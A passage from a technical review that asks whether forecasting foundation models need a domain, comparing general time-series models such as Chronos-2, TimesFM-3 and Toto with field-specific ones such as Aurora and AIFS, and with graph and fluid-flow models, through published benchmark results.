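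Jagd and colleagues did not test a general time-series model. Many general models expect regular series, but the patient records in this study are irregular and mostly blank, since a nurse may take blood once a day and a monitor may record every minute. Jagd and colleagues suggest adding weather or electricity data to the pretraining to see whether it helps.

### Servers and power grids

*This Time is Different* reports that Datadog's first Toto model, a 151-million-parameter model from 2025, had the best results on BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 series from Datadog's own monitoring systems. Specializing in one field may not be the only reason. Toto's training data included other measurements from the same company, so the benchmark resembled data it had trained on, which was mostly not true for its rivals. Its corpus was also 4 to 10 times larger than theirs, and its design was new.

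Toto was trained on public datasets and artificial series as well as server data, and it led both general forecasting benchmarks and BOOM. Its lead on BOOM may therefore come from being a better model overall rather than from the server data. To measure the value of that data, Datadog would have to train a second version of Toto on an equally large corpus without it and compare the two versions on BOOM.

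In electricity forecasting, the result depends heavily on which models are compared. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas) tested six general models on 17 months of hourly load from Poland's national grid, recorded in 2024 and 2025. In forecasts of the next 12 hours, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial had percentage errors of just under 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. In forecasts of the next four weeks, the error was 6.4% for Chronos-2 and 19% for ARIMA.

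These are large margins over weak methods. The ARIMA model had a fixed form, and the other statistical methods were an average and a random walk. None of them repeated the previous day or week, which is the obvious baseline for electricity demand. Michael and colleagues also trained a version of PatchTST, but limited it to one layer and gave it only a short stretch of history to learn from. A grid operator would use temperature forecasts, a holiday calendar and years of records. The study supports the claim that general models are useful, but it doesn't compare them with the methods specialists use.

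### Competitions won without general forecasters

As evidence, Ma and colleagues list the methods that did best in three forecasting competitions, where entrants have a strong incentive to use whatever works.

| Competition | Teams | Winning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Optiver, Trading at the Close | 3,225 | Hand-built features with a combination of CatBoost and neural networks |
| Jane Street, Market Prediction | 4,085 | Two neural networks and boosted decision trees |
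| M6 | 226 | Among the top nine: four statistical, three machine-learning, one based on judgement, one unspecified |

No winner is known to have used the elaborate networks that researchers design for time series in general. Ma and colleagues found that the methods in nine academic papers on finance, weather, health and traffic did not use these networks either, and were built from standard components.

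The list shows that experts can win without such networks. We can't tell from it whether they would have lost with them, because it doesn't record who tried them. All three competitions concerned financial markets, where general models help least, and took place before Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 existed. The winning methods were hardly specific to finance. CatBoost works on any table, and four of the top nine in M6 used traditional time-series methods, which apply to any series. The winners of the Optiver competition added knowledge of which features to compute.

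Ma and colleagues anticipate the objection that a general model saves labour even if an expert can beat it. They accept this for a quick baseline, but argue that in high-stakes fields the aim is to come as close as possible to the best achievable accuracy. They propose a system that studies a new series and selects a specialised model for it. The system would still be general, although the forecasting models inside it would be narrow.

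### When a field is not enough

Foundation models for a single science often struggled in 2024, which suggests that a foundation model needs more than a shared mechanism. Xu and colleagues (2024) compared foundation models for genomics, satellite images and time series with ordinary models trained on the task at hand in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. The foundation models had not yet surpassed the ordinary ones in any of the three areas.

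The ordinary models were simple but carefully tuned. For satellite images, standard image networks with small changes matched the best foundation models. For time series, the researchers used an autoregressive model, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. They included values from far back and fitted the model on a graphics processor. It forecast better than every open-source foundation model they tested, and the whole procedure was 3.5 times faster than fine-tuning any of those models once.

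The ordinary models remained competitive even when labelled data were scarce, which is when foundation models should have the biggest advantage. Only one foundation model beat the ordinary models in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics.

Xu and colleagues treat time series as a specialised area alongside genomics, although time series is a data type and genomics is a domain. Their result therefore counts against both kinds of foundation model as they stood in 2024. It suggests that earlier researchers building either kind had compared their models with weak baselines.

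Later pretrained models for time series have done better. In the tests on data from 2026, they usually ranked first, though often only slightly ahead of networks trained on the series themselves.

In medicine, Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence since then for a field-specific model. On 12 of 15 tasks, their model, CARMEN, significantly beat two networks trained specifically for the task. Its advantage nearly vanished on two tasks with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, sleep apnea and low blood pressure during surgery, where the same design without pretraining came within 0.01 AUROC of CARMEN's score.

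## Can domain knowledge be supplied when the model is used?

A general model doesn't need to hold a field's knowledge in its parameters if the user can supply that knowledge with each forecast. A shop owner can mark a coming public holiday in a calendar, add records from similar shops, train the model further on the shop's own sales, or describe the situation in words. An AI agent could also collect such information and build a small model for that one shop. These methods, if they work, would weaken the objection by Dai and colleagues that the same numbers can mean different things in different fields.

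### Covariates

*The Arrow of Time*, a paper on forecasting with models for tables, lists prices in retail, temperature for electricity demand, and fuel costs for electricity prices as typical covariates. It notes that most time-series foundation models ignore covariates. TimesFM-3 and Amazon's Chronos-2 are exceptions.

In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain that users of Amazon's model put related series into a group, such as a shop's sales, promotions and opening days. Like TimesFM-3, the network alternates between attention over time and attention across series, which Amazon calls group attention. Series in different groups can't affect each other. The model's original report, *Chronos-2* (2025), explains that the order of series within a group makes no difference because group attention uses no information about position.

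The model has to infer from the history how the series are related. Amazon trained it to do this on artificial data, using programs that linked random series to one another. Some links were immediate, as when a holiday affects several shops at once, and others were delayed, as when advertising raises sales a few weeks later.

One example from Ansari and colleagues resembles the flat line that Dai and colleagues use to argue against general models. A shop closes for an extended period and its sales drop to zero. The sales record alone was ambiguous, and Chronos-2 produced very wide forecast intervals from it. Adding a covariate of zeros and ones to show when the shop was open resolved the ambiguity. The intervals then stayed narrow during the closure, and the forecast rose again at the reopening.

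Group attention raised Chronos-2's skill score by 4.1 percentage points on the 100 tasks of fev-bench. The average gain is probably larger on the 68 tasks with covariates or several related series, since the other 32 have little information for group attention to use.

Rivers show a much larger effect. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 1,582 German river catchments, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard score in hydrology:

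$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *y* is the actual flow, *ŷ* the predicted flow and *ȳ* the average flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.15 when given only past flow. It reached 0.68 when given weather series as covariates, although Ansari and colleagues say it had never trained on river flows. A set of networks built for hydrology and trained on these catchments scored 0.90, so the covariates closed about 70% of the gap between Chronos-2 and the hydrology networks. Part of the remaining gap may exist because only the hydrology networks received soil type and elevation.

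### Simple patterns that the models miss

A covariate can help even when its future values are unknown, if it changes before the target does. High water at Montague on the Delaware River reaches Trenton, about 100 miles downstream, roughly 14 hours later. The last 14 hours of readings at Montague therefore contain much of what a forecaster needs to predict the next 14 hours at Trenton.

Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues tested this ability in *Foundations without Fundamentals* with SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 kinds of artificial series that are either easy to continue or known to be unpredictable. In one test, each model received 208 past values of a series and an exact copy of the series running 48 steps ahead. Outputting the copy's last 48 values would have given a perfect forecast. On random walks, the copy only reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating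 the latest value, so the model hardly used it.

Moirai and Toto did far worse with the copy than without it. With the copy, their error was about five times that of repeating the latest value. The way the test passed them the data may partly explain this, because their errors were almost identical on several kinds of series even though the two models have different designs.

Chronos-2 reproduced the values almost perfectly when the researchers supplied them as a covariate with a known future. This may be because group attention combines tokens for the same period, so a covariate that covers the forecast period lines up with the target. To use a leading indicator, the model must also carry the indicator's values forward by the right number of steps.

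On the Delaware River, Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on the two gauges. Adding the upstream readings cut DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74. With those readings, DLinear's squared error was 25% lower than Chronos-2's. A user who knows about the delay may get better forecasts from Chronos-2 by shifting the Montague record forward 14 hours, which makes it a covariate with known future values, a type of input the model handles well.

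Exponential growth was another weakness. Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly, but on exponential series its forecasts changed only about half as much per step as the actual values. This may be because these models have learned a prior against explosive growth, as shako suspects, and such a prior would often be sensible for a shop's sales. A user who knows that growth is exponential, as in the early days of an epidemic, can take logarithms first, which turns the curve into a straight line.

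These remedies work only if the user knows the delay or the kind of growth. A model that accepts domain knowledge is less useful to a retailer who has no one to provide it.

### Related series as examples

Google's researchers developed a way to give TimesFM examples from related time series. For a new shop with no record of a previous December, the examples could be records from other shops in the same chain. The researchers call this in-context fine-tuning, but adding examples does not change the model's parameters.

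*In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Das, Faw and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with highway traffic. The input contains a week of hourly traffic on one highway, preceded by records from nearby highways. Joining these records with nothing between them would mislead the model, because a rise on one road followed by a fall on another looks like a single peak. The researchers therefore put a separator token after each example. They took a version of TimesFM that had completed its usual training and trained it further on inputs of this form, so that it learned to apply patterns from the examples to the series it was forecasting.

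Sen and Zhou report results on 23 datasets that the model had never trained on. With examples from the same dataset, its error was 6.8% lower than that of the original TimesFM. It was as accurate as a version of TimesFM fine-tuned separately on each dataset. Some examples were earlier stretches of the series being forecast, so part of the gain may come from a longer history rather than from other series. More examples also make each forecast slower.

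Chronos-2 can use related series through group attention. Ansari and colleagues used it to forecast German consumer prices for 110 product groups. When the model forecast each product group separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related product groups together, such as all foods, it was more accurate than both methods for most of them.

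Amazon also used Chronos-2 to forecast respiratory infections in 31 European countries and compared the results with a combined forecast from many research teams, some of which model how diseases spread. Chronos-2 was about as accurate one week ahead and significantly better beyond that, and forecasting the countries together improved its forecasts further. Amazon was testing its own model, but the comparison is demanding because health authorities use the combined forecast.

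### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning puts domain knowledge into the parameters, giving the user a specialised copy of a general model. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm that Ding and colleagues found when financial data was mixed with other data. On the German rivers, it raised Chronos-2 to the level of the specialist networks, although Chronos-2 did not have the data on soil and elevation.

Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, tested it more widely, on 95 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length from GIFT-Eval. They compared adjusting all of Chronos-2's parameters with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to each table of parameters *W*:

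$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, *B* can be 1,000 by 8 and *A* can be 8 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The table below shows quantile loss relative to seasonal naive.

| Size of dataset | No fine-tuning | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 |

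LoRA reduced the loss by 2% to 3% on medium and large datasets but raised it by 13% on small ones. Adjusting all parameters raised the loss at every size. Laglil and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, and better settings might have helped. Chronos-2 had also been trained on some of this data, which left less to gain from fine-tuning. Even so, fine-tuning seems least useful to people with short records, such as the 24 monthly observations that shako describes as common in business. They would probably do better to supply related series as examples.

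Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already has. For example, training Chronos-2 on some simple patterns made it worse at others. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it on all 28 kinds of series at once, typical errors fell by only 1% to 5%, and the model still made little use of leading indicators. They suspect that the network's design can't handle all these patterns together. But they adjusted all the parameters, at the same learning rate that did harm in Laglil and colleagues' tests, so the training method could be the cause instead. Training on leading indicators alone did help. On random walks, it reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.77 times the error from repeating the latest value.

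### Text

Past sales figures don't contain the information that a shop will close next week for repairs, but one sentence of text can supply it. Context is Key, a benchmark by Williams and colleagues, has 355 forecasting problems of 71 types in which such text is essential. Its score is a version of CRPS that focuses on the part of the forecast that matters most for the problem, and lower is better.

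*OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its own model, TeeMoE, and many other systems. The forecasting models in the paper's table received only the numbers.

| System | Reads the text | Error on Context is Key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correcting forecasts by Chronos | Yes | 0.110 |
| TeeMoE | Yes | 0.115 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not adapted to time series | Yes | 0.151 |
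| Toto 2.0 (largest) | No | 0.333 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 0.358 |
| TimesFM-3 | No | 0.491 |

An ordinary language model had less than half the error of the best forecasting model. TimesFM-3, the strongest of the three forecasting models on GIFT-Eval, did worst here, so skill with numbers doesn't make up for the missing text. But Williams and colleagues chose problems that require the text, so the results don't show how often text helps in everyday forecasting. On the more ordinary data used to test Pythia, descriptions, dated events and related series together reduced the error by only about 2%.

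TeeMoE combines numerical forecasting and text in one system. It is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained three LoRA corrections for it, one to improve numerical forecasts, one to forecast from text and numbers, and one to answer questions about series. For each request, a small controller sets the strength of each correction and selects whether to output a numerical forecast or text.

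For purely numerical requests, TeeMoE runs 13 existing forecasting models. A separate program combines their forecasts, weighting each model by its predicted accuracy on the series, and the language model then makes a small adjustment. On GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, TeeMoE had an average MASE rank of 19.99, the third best in late September 2026, compared with 29.2 for TimesFM-3 alone. The combined forecast had an average rank of 20.66 before the language model adjusted it, so TeeMoE's good result on numbers comes mostly from combining general forecasting models.

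When a request includes important text, the language model writes the future values itself, without using the 13 forecasters. So TeeMoE shows that one system can do well on both kinds of task, but it doesn't show that its numerical forecasters and its reading of text improve each other. The combination of Claude and Chronos comes closer to showing that, because its language model revises a numerical forecast.

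### Controllers and agents

In the abstract of an invited talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Christoph Bergmeir (2024) argues that training on ever more data isn't always beneficial and that the way forward is multimodal models, which also take in text and other kinds of data. The results on Context is Key support him where the text contains information that the history doesn't.

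Dai and colleagues do not want language models to handle the numbers, and they propose a system with three parts. Suppose a council announces that it will close the road outside a shop for two weeks. A "perceiver" turns the notice into a signal. A "controller" decides whether the closure calls for a different forecasting method, and a "solver" makes the forecast with the closure as an input.

They anticipate the objection that a controller for every field would itself be a universal model, and reply that choosing a method is much simpler than forecasting a whole series. That is true when the choice is between a few known situations. But someone must have built a suitable solver for each situation, and a controller that reads notices about roads, strikes and epidemics needs very broad knowledge, which in practice would come from a language model.

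The proposal also leaves room for general forecasting models, although the paper's title calls them a category error. In one of its four versions, the solver is a large time-series foundation model, and the controller corrects the model's forecasts using its recent errors. In another, a language model writes and runs its own statistical code. Dai and colleagues expect this version to have the highest potential but give unreliable results, and they consider it too expensive except for infrequent, complex decisions.

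They would judge such systems by time to recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change until the error returns to its earlier average. If a shop's forecasts usually miss by 5 cones, and miss by 40, 25, 12 and 4 on the first four days after a road closure, the time to recovery is four days. One lucky forecast would also count as recovery, so they suggest measuring separately whether a system notices the change. They have not tested any of the four versions.

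shako would go further and give each customer account its own agent. The agent would study the company's data and circumstances, choose a small statistical model that fits them, and explain the choice. Experts have always been able to do this, but not for thousands of series a night. Before one important release at Amazon, five people came in on a Saturday to review and adjust thousands of forecasts by hand. shako also reports always being able to beat an automated system by going through its forecasts one at a time and looking up more information.

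People can read an agent's small model and object to it. If a manager says that the forecast ignores Christmas, someone can check and correct the model. But shako acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify that an agent has chosen the right model, and offers no test of such agents. The GIFT-Eval ranking that Chen and colleagues use includes one agent, EXAONE Forecast Agent, in second place. Its average rank of 19.93 is almost the same as TeeMoE's, and the result doesn't show whether small models built for each series would beat general ones.

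### If the domain can be an input

A model that takes its domain knowledge from the user must learn in training how to infer from past records how one series affects another. It doesn't need to learn specific effects, such as how rain affects rivers. Chronos-2 learned this general skill from artificial series that belong to no domain, and its results on German rivers are good evidence that a model for a whole data type can have it.

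Text is different because the model must already have learned what the words mean. A forecaster can use the sentence "the shop is closed on Monday for a public holiday" only if it has learned how holidays affect shops, and language models learn that from text. Their success on the Context is Key benchmark is therefore better evidence for a general model of both language and numbers than for one trained only on time series.

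Some knowledge is also hard to supply with each request. Even with the weather as an input, Chronos-2 scored 0.68 on rivers, and it needed training on river data to match the specialists. Global weather is even harder to supply, because tomorrow's temperature in one city depends on winds, pressure and moisture across much of the globe and at many heights. Chronos-2 accepts groups of series, but it receives no information about the relative locations of their measurements, and it would have to infer the physics of the atmosphere from at most 8,192 past time steps.

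## Why have weather models succeeded, and what does that show?

Foundation models for a single domain have done best in weather forecasting. One such model, Aurora, forecasts air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones as well as the weather, and it often beats the specialised systems that public agencies run. Aurora's developers trained it on one domain, but it also receives data on the entire atmosphere, whereas a time-series foundation model would usually receive the readings of a single weather station. Either the single-domain training or the fuller input could explain Aurora's success, and only the first explanation would support the view that a foundation model needs a domain.

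### One atmosphere and one consistent record

All weather records describe the same atmosphere, which obeys the same physical laws everywhere. Developers can supply permanent differences between places, such as mountains and coastlines, as fixed inputs. A model can therefore learn something about storms in the North Atlantic from storms in the North Pacific. Dai and colleagues require a modality to have regularities that hold wherever the data come from, and weather data have many regularities of this kind.

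The raw observations are less uniform. Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations measure different things at different times, and coverage was much thinner in 1940 than it is now. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or ECMWF, combines them into a consistent global record named ERA5. Every 12 hours of the historical record, its system takes a short forecast from a physics-based model and corrects it with the new observations. Suppose the forecast for a town is 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 14 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its squared error:

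$$\frac{12\times\tfrac14+14\times 1}{\tfrac14+1}=13.6$$

The real calculation covers the whole globe at once and uses the laws of physics to estimate conditions in places without a thermometer. Forecasters call the result an analysis, and a long series of analyses of past weather a reanalysis.

ERA5 has hourly values since 1940 on a 31 km grid, with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km, according to ECMWF. Most AI weather models use a version with a point every 0.25 degrees, which gives about a million points. A snapshot of the atmosphere with four variables at the surface and five at each of 13 heights contains about 72 million numbers.

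### Aurora

In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) pretrained Aurora, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of data. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an independent assessment of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, the data included both ERA5 and an American reanalysis, past forecasts by European and American weather services, and climate simulations.

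Aurora predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the previous one. It then treats its prediction as the current state and repeats the process, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. An encoder handles each variable as an image, cuts the images into patches, and compresses all the heights into three layers. This lets Aurora accept datasets with different variables, heights and resolutions. In the transformer that follows, each patch exchanges information only with nearby patches, but the boundaries of these neighbourhoods shift in every other transformer layer, so information can spread further. A decoder then turns the result back into maps of temperature, wind and other variables.

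Bodnar and colleagues then adapted the model to several tasks and compared it with the systems agencies use. Each target in the table is one combination of variable, height and lead time.

| Task | Forecast length | Compared with | Aurora's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 5 days | Europe's atmospheric chemistry model | Equal or better on 74% of targets |
| Ocean waves | 10 days | ECMWF's wave model | Equal or better on 86% of targets |
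| Cyclone tracks | 5 days | Official forecasts from seven centres | Better than every centre |
| Weather on a 0.1° grid | 10 days | ECMWF's physics-based model | Better on 92% of targets |

Aurora predicted cyclone tracks without special training on cyclones. The researchers used a version fine-tuned for ordinary weather and followed the point of lowest pressure in its forecasts. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, its track errors were 6% smaller than those of the official forecasts one day ahead and 20% to 25% smaller at two to five days. Four days before Typhoon Doksuri struck in 2023, Aurora correctly predicted landfall in the northern Philippines, while official forecasts placed the storm off northern Taiwan.

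Most of these comparisons judge accuracy against an analysis, which comes partly from the physics-based model itself. But Bodnar and colleagues also checked wind and temperature forecasts against readings from more than 13,000 stations, and Aurora beat ECMWF's physics-based model at every lead time up to ten days.

On air pollution, the pretrained Aurora model was on average 54% better than the same network trained only on pollution data. Pollution also depends on traffic, factories and chemical reactions, so what Aurora learned from weather carried over to a field with partly different causes. On the 0.1° grid, for which data go back only to 2016, pretraining improved results by 25%. Each adaptation took a small team four to eight weeks, whereas a physics-based model typically takes years to develop.

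Aurora's accuracy improved steadily as the researchers added pretraining datasets, especially for extreme values. Making the model ten times larger improved accuracy by about 6%. But the added datasets were nearly all forecasts, reconstructions or simulations of the same atmosphere. A climate simulation, for example, adds storms that never happened but could have. The experiment is evidence that varied data from within a domain helps, but it did not test whether electricity or sales data would have helped too.

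### Weather models in daily use

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF put its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into full operation on 25 February 2025. In June, ECMWF added a version that produces an ensemble, which is a set of possible forecasts. In a comparison by ECMWF, the AI ensemble was up to 25% better than the physics-based one, but worse at forecasting temperatures high in the atmosphere.

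Version 2 of AIFS, which went live on 12 May 2026, also forecasts waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports that both forecasts are more accurate than those of its physics-based model. Chelsea Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. From the second week to the sixth, it is about as skilful as the physics-based ensemble and has smaller systematic errors. Its developers trained it on ERA5 and then on more recent analyses, and held out 2007 to 2011 for testing. They needed several years of test data because the events that make such long forecasts possible, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere, happen only a few times a year.

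These models still depend on the physics-based system, because each AIFS forecast starts from that system's latest analysis. ECMWF upgraded the system in May 2026, with better sea-ice modelling and closer links between ocean and atmosphere. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that the existing AIFS did worse when it started from the new analysis. Fine-tuning on only the five months of data they had from the new system either overfitted the model or taught it too little, so they mixed in older data. This worked better, but some errors in Arctic temperature were still about 30% larger than before the upgrade when measured against each system's own analysis. The forecasts worsened less when measured against observations.

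An earlier upgrade caused "Rain Pox", the name ECMWF (2026) uses in its slides for patches of unphysical rain far from any real weather system. One cause was a change in the soil-moisture values that AIFS starts from. In both cases the physics of the atmosphere was the same as before, and only ECMWF's way of estimating the atmosphere's state had changed. A model can therefore work poorly on data from a different source even when the underlying mechanism is the same.

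ECMWF is also testing a model that doesn't use analyses. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a version of AIFS trained only on observations from satellites, stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. AI-DOP processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps to estimate the current state, then makes its forecast. ECMWF says earlier experiments produced skilful forecasts several days ahead, and it now runs a prototype every day. If AI-DOP eventually matches AIFS, that would show that a carefully reconstructed record like ERA5 is helpful but not essential.

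### A domain, or the whole atmosphere?

Air moving at 10 metres per second travels about 860 km in a day, so the air that will reach Melbourne tomorrow is far away today, and no thermometer in Melbourne has measured it. A model with only a Melbourne thermometer's record can learn what usually follows a hot afternoon, but Aurora can also use the position of a cold front that is still over the sea. Training the first model on more weather data can't make up for this missing information.

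The table separates the effect of the training data from that of the inputs.

| | One station's history as input | The whole atmosphere as input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on weather | A network trained on station records | Aurora, AIFS |
| Trained on many domains | TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 | – |

Comparing the two models in the left column would show how much it helps to train on a single domain, and comparing the two in the top row would show how much it helps to have data on the whole atmosphere. All the models would have to forecast the same variables at the same stations on the same dates. The networks in the left column should also have the same design and size.

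The evidence so far suggests that weather models have succeeded because of their inputs. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests on hourly weather, training only on weather gave no advantage over the best general model, although some of the general models had also trained on weather. But giving Chronos-2 weather covariates as inputs greatly improved its forecasts for German rivers.

In *PeakWeather*, Zambon, Cattaneo and colleagues (2025) assemble a dataset well suited to a fuller test. It contains readings taken every ten minutes at 302 Swiss stations from January 2017 to October 2025, descriptions of the surrounding terrain, and physics-based forecasts on a 1 km grid. The researchers use it to compare wind forecasts from recurrent networks, networks that link several stations, general time-series models and the physics-based system. They note that models based only on observations have done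 well up to a few hours ahead, but that physics-based forecasts are generally more accurate beyond that.

Distance could explain that limit. The main Swiss stations are on average 18 km from their five nearest neighbours, and air moving at 10 metres per second travels that far in half an hour. It crosses the whole country in about ten hours, so the air that arrives after that comes from outside the network. AI-DOP also relies only on observations, but they come from all over the world, which may be why it can forecast days ahead.

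Some researchers who work with station data report the opposite. *On the Integration of Spatial-Temporal Knowledge* (2024) presents LightWeather, a station-based model that had much lower error at stations than two gridded products, ERA5 and the American GFS forecast. But ERA5 reconstructs past weather, so its errors aren't forecasting errors. They probably come largely from the difference between a grid cell's average and conditions at one point, such as in a narrow valley. *TSSM* (2026), which presents another station-based model, likewise argues that gridded forecasts can miss local extremes. A fair test should therefore correct the gridded forecasts for each station's usual bias before scoring them.

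Supporters of domain models can reply that the two explanations are connected. Aurora can take the whole atmosphere as input only because its developers knew which variables matter and how to arrange them by latitude, longitude and height. This is a good reason to design inputs around a domain, but it isn't evidence that training on other domains makes a model worse. Maps of physical quantities are a data type, and researchers have tried to build general models for them.

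### How wide can a domain be?

Several groups, including Polymathic AI, have pretrained models on simulations of many physical systems at once. Polymathic AI researchers also contributed to *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, the October 2026 study of fluid flows. According to that study's review of earlier work, these multi-physics models perform well on the systems they trained on, adapt better to new ones than untrained networks do, and can extend to real experiments. The models usually take several consecutive frames of a simulation as input and can infer the physics from them. The frames play the same role as a series' history for a TSFM.

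The fluid-flow study covers a narrower range, since it uses a single set of equations, though the objects are very different. The researchers trained a specialist network on each of six datasets of simulated air flow around cars or wings, and a joint network on all six. Every network had 32 million parameters. The table shows the error relative to the size of the true values, so predicting zero everywhere would score 1.

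| Dataset | Its own specialist | Best of the other specialists | Joint model | Joint model, six times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ (cars) | 0.143 | 0.421 | 0.174 | 0.150 |
| DrivAerML (cars) | 0.048 | 0.401 | 0.134 | 0.073 |
| WindsorML (simplified cars) | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Emmi Wing (tapered wings) | 0.030 | 0.648 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| SuperWing (kinked wings) | 0.047 | 0.668 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
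| Double-Delta (delta wings) | 0.057 | 0.956 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

With equal size and training, each specialist beat the joint model on its own dataset. The joint model's error was 12% higher on WindsorML and nearly three times as high on DrivAerML. But each dataset made up only about a sixth of the joint model's training. With six times the training, equal to the six specialists' total, it beat the specialists on two datasets and its error came within 11% of theirs on three others. A developer with a fixed training budget for all six tasks could therefore train one network of the same size instead of six and lose little accuracy, except on DrivAerML.

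The specialists did badly on everything but their own data, even though all the flows obey the same equations. DrivAerNet++ and DrivAerML contain variations of the same car design, simulated with different methods, yet the specialist trained on each dataset had an error of at least 0.4 on the other. Like the upgrades at ECMWF, this suggests that a common mechanism doesn't guarantee good predictions on data from another source. Weather models rarely face such a test, because ERA5 covers the whole planet and so no continent is missing from their training data.

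The researchers also tested the joint model on unfamiliar objects, including a submarine. With no further training, its errors on four new datasets ranged from 0.31 to 0.90. On a passenger plane, it did worse than an untrained network (0.90 against 0.81). After fine-tuning on just two submarine simulations, however, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the best specialist model and 0.39 for a network without pretraining.

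Knowledge of physics helped put air and water on the same scale. Engineers divide pressure differences by a reference pressure, ½*ρU*², where *ρ* is the fluid's density and *U* its speed. The reference pressure is about 530 pascals for a car at 30 metres per second in air and about 12,500 pascals for the submarine at 5 metres per second in water. After the division, the pressure difference at the nose, where the flow comes to rest, is about 1 in both cases. TimesFM-3 rescales data without using physical constants.

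Another experiment posed a problem like that of identical histories with different futures. A network received wings simulated at several angles to the wind, but not the angles themselves, so one shape could have several correct answers. Its error was 0.450. When it also received another simulation at the same angle, the error fell to 0.076, almost as low as when it received the angle itself (0.068). So a model covering varied conditions can work well without labels if its input contains an example that reveals the conditions.

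Other researchers want to extend Earth models to human activity. *A harmonised dataset for Earth system foundation models* (Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni, 2026) puts hundreds of variables, from rainfall and land use to infrastructure and economic indicators, on a common 0.25° grid. The variables cover the same locations, but no common physical law governs them, so the collection is closer to a data type than ERA5 is. The data are annual, so even eight decades would provide only 80 time steps. A model trained on them would have to learn mostly from differences between places.

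## Can one model serve any graph, or only graphs of one kind?

A graph's nodes and links can represent almost anything, so graphs are a demanding test of whether one model can serve a whole data type. Most nodes also have features, such as a user's age and number of posts. Developers usually train graph models for one of three tasks. A platform looking for fraudulent accounts labels nodes. A shop that recommends products predicts missing links between customers and products. A drug company screening for toxic molecules labels whole graphs, because each molecule is a separate graph.

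### Why graphs have less in common than time series

*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) contains 14 node-prediction tasks built from industrial data. The table describes four of them. Its last column shows how strongly the quantity to be predicted is correlated between linked nodes.

| Nodes (quantity to predict) | Meaning of a link | Features per node | Links per node | Correlation |
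|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road segments (traffic speed) | One leads into the other | 26 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Twitch users (views) | They follow each other | 4 | 81 | −0.41 |
| H&M products (price) | The same customers often buy both | 41 | 461 | 0.12 |
| Websites (visitors) | A user clicked from one to the other | 267 | 9 | −0.21 |

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Traffic moves at similar speeds on adjoining roads, so the average speed on neighbouring roads is a good first guess for the speed on a given road. On Twitch, averaging a user's neighbours gives a misleading guess, probably because many users with small audiences are linked to popular ones.

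The features are an even more basic obstacle. The standard model for this kind of data is a graph neural network, or GNN, which repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. A simple version of one step is

$$X'=\sigma(\bar A X W)$$

where *X* has a row for each node and a column for each feature. Multiplying by *Ā* replaces each row with the average of the node's neighbours, *W* holds the learned parameters, and *σ* is a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero. *W* needs a row for every feature, so a GNN trained on the four Twitch features can't even accept the 267 website features. Time-series models avoid this problem because every series is a single column of numbers.

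Developers commonly handle differences in features between graphs in two ways. One is to turn all features into text and have a language model convert the text into equal-length lists of numbers. This works well for paper abstracts but is less natural for a table of prices and click counts. The other is to compress every graph's features into the same number of columns, as Tong, Shan and colleagues (2026) do in *More Domains, No Gains?*. The columns still don't mean the same thing from graph to graph. The first might mostly reflect price in one graph and age in another.

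In *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) conclude that graphs are better seen as a way to represent data from many domains than as a domain of their own. Dai and colleagues make much the same objection to time-series models, but the differences between domains are larger for graphs.

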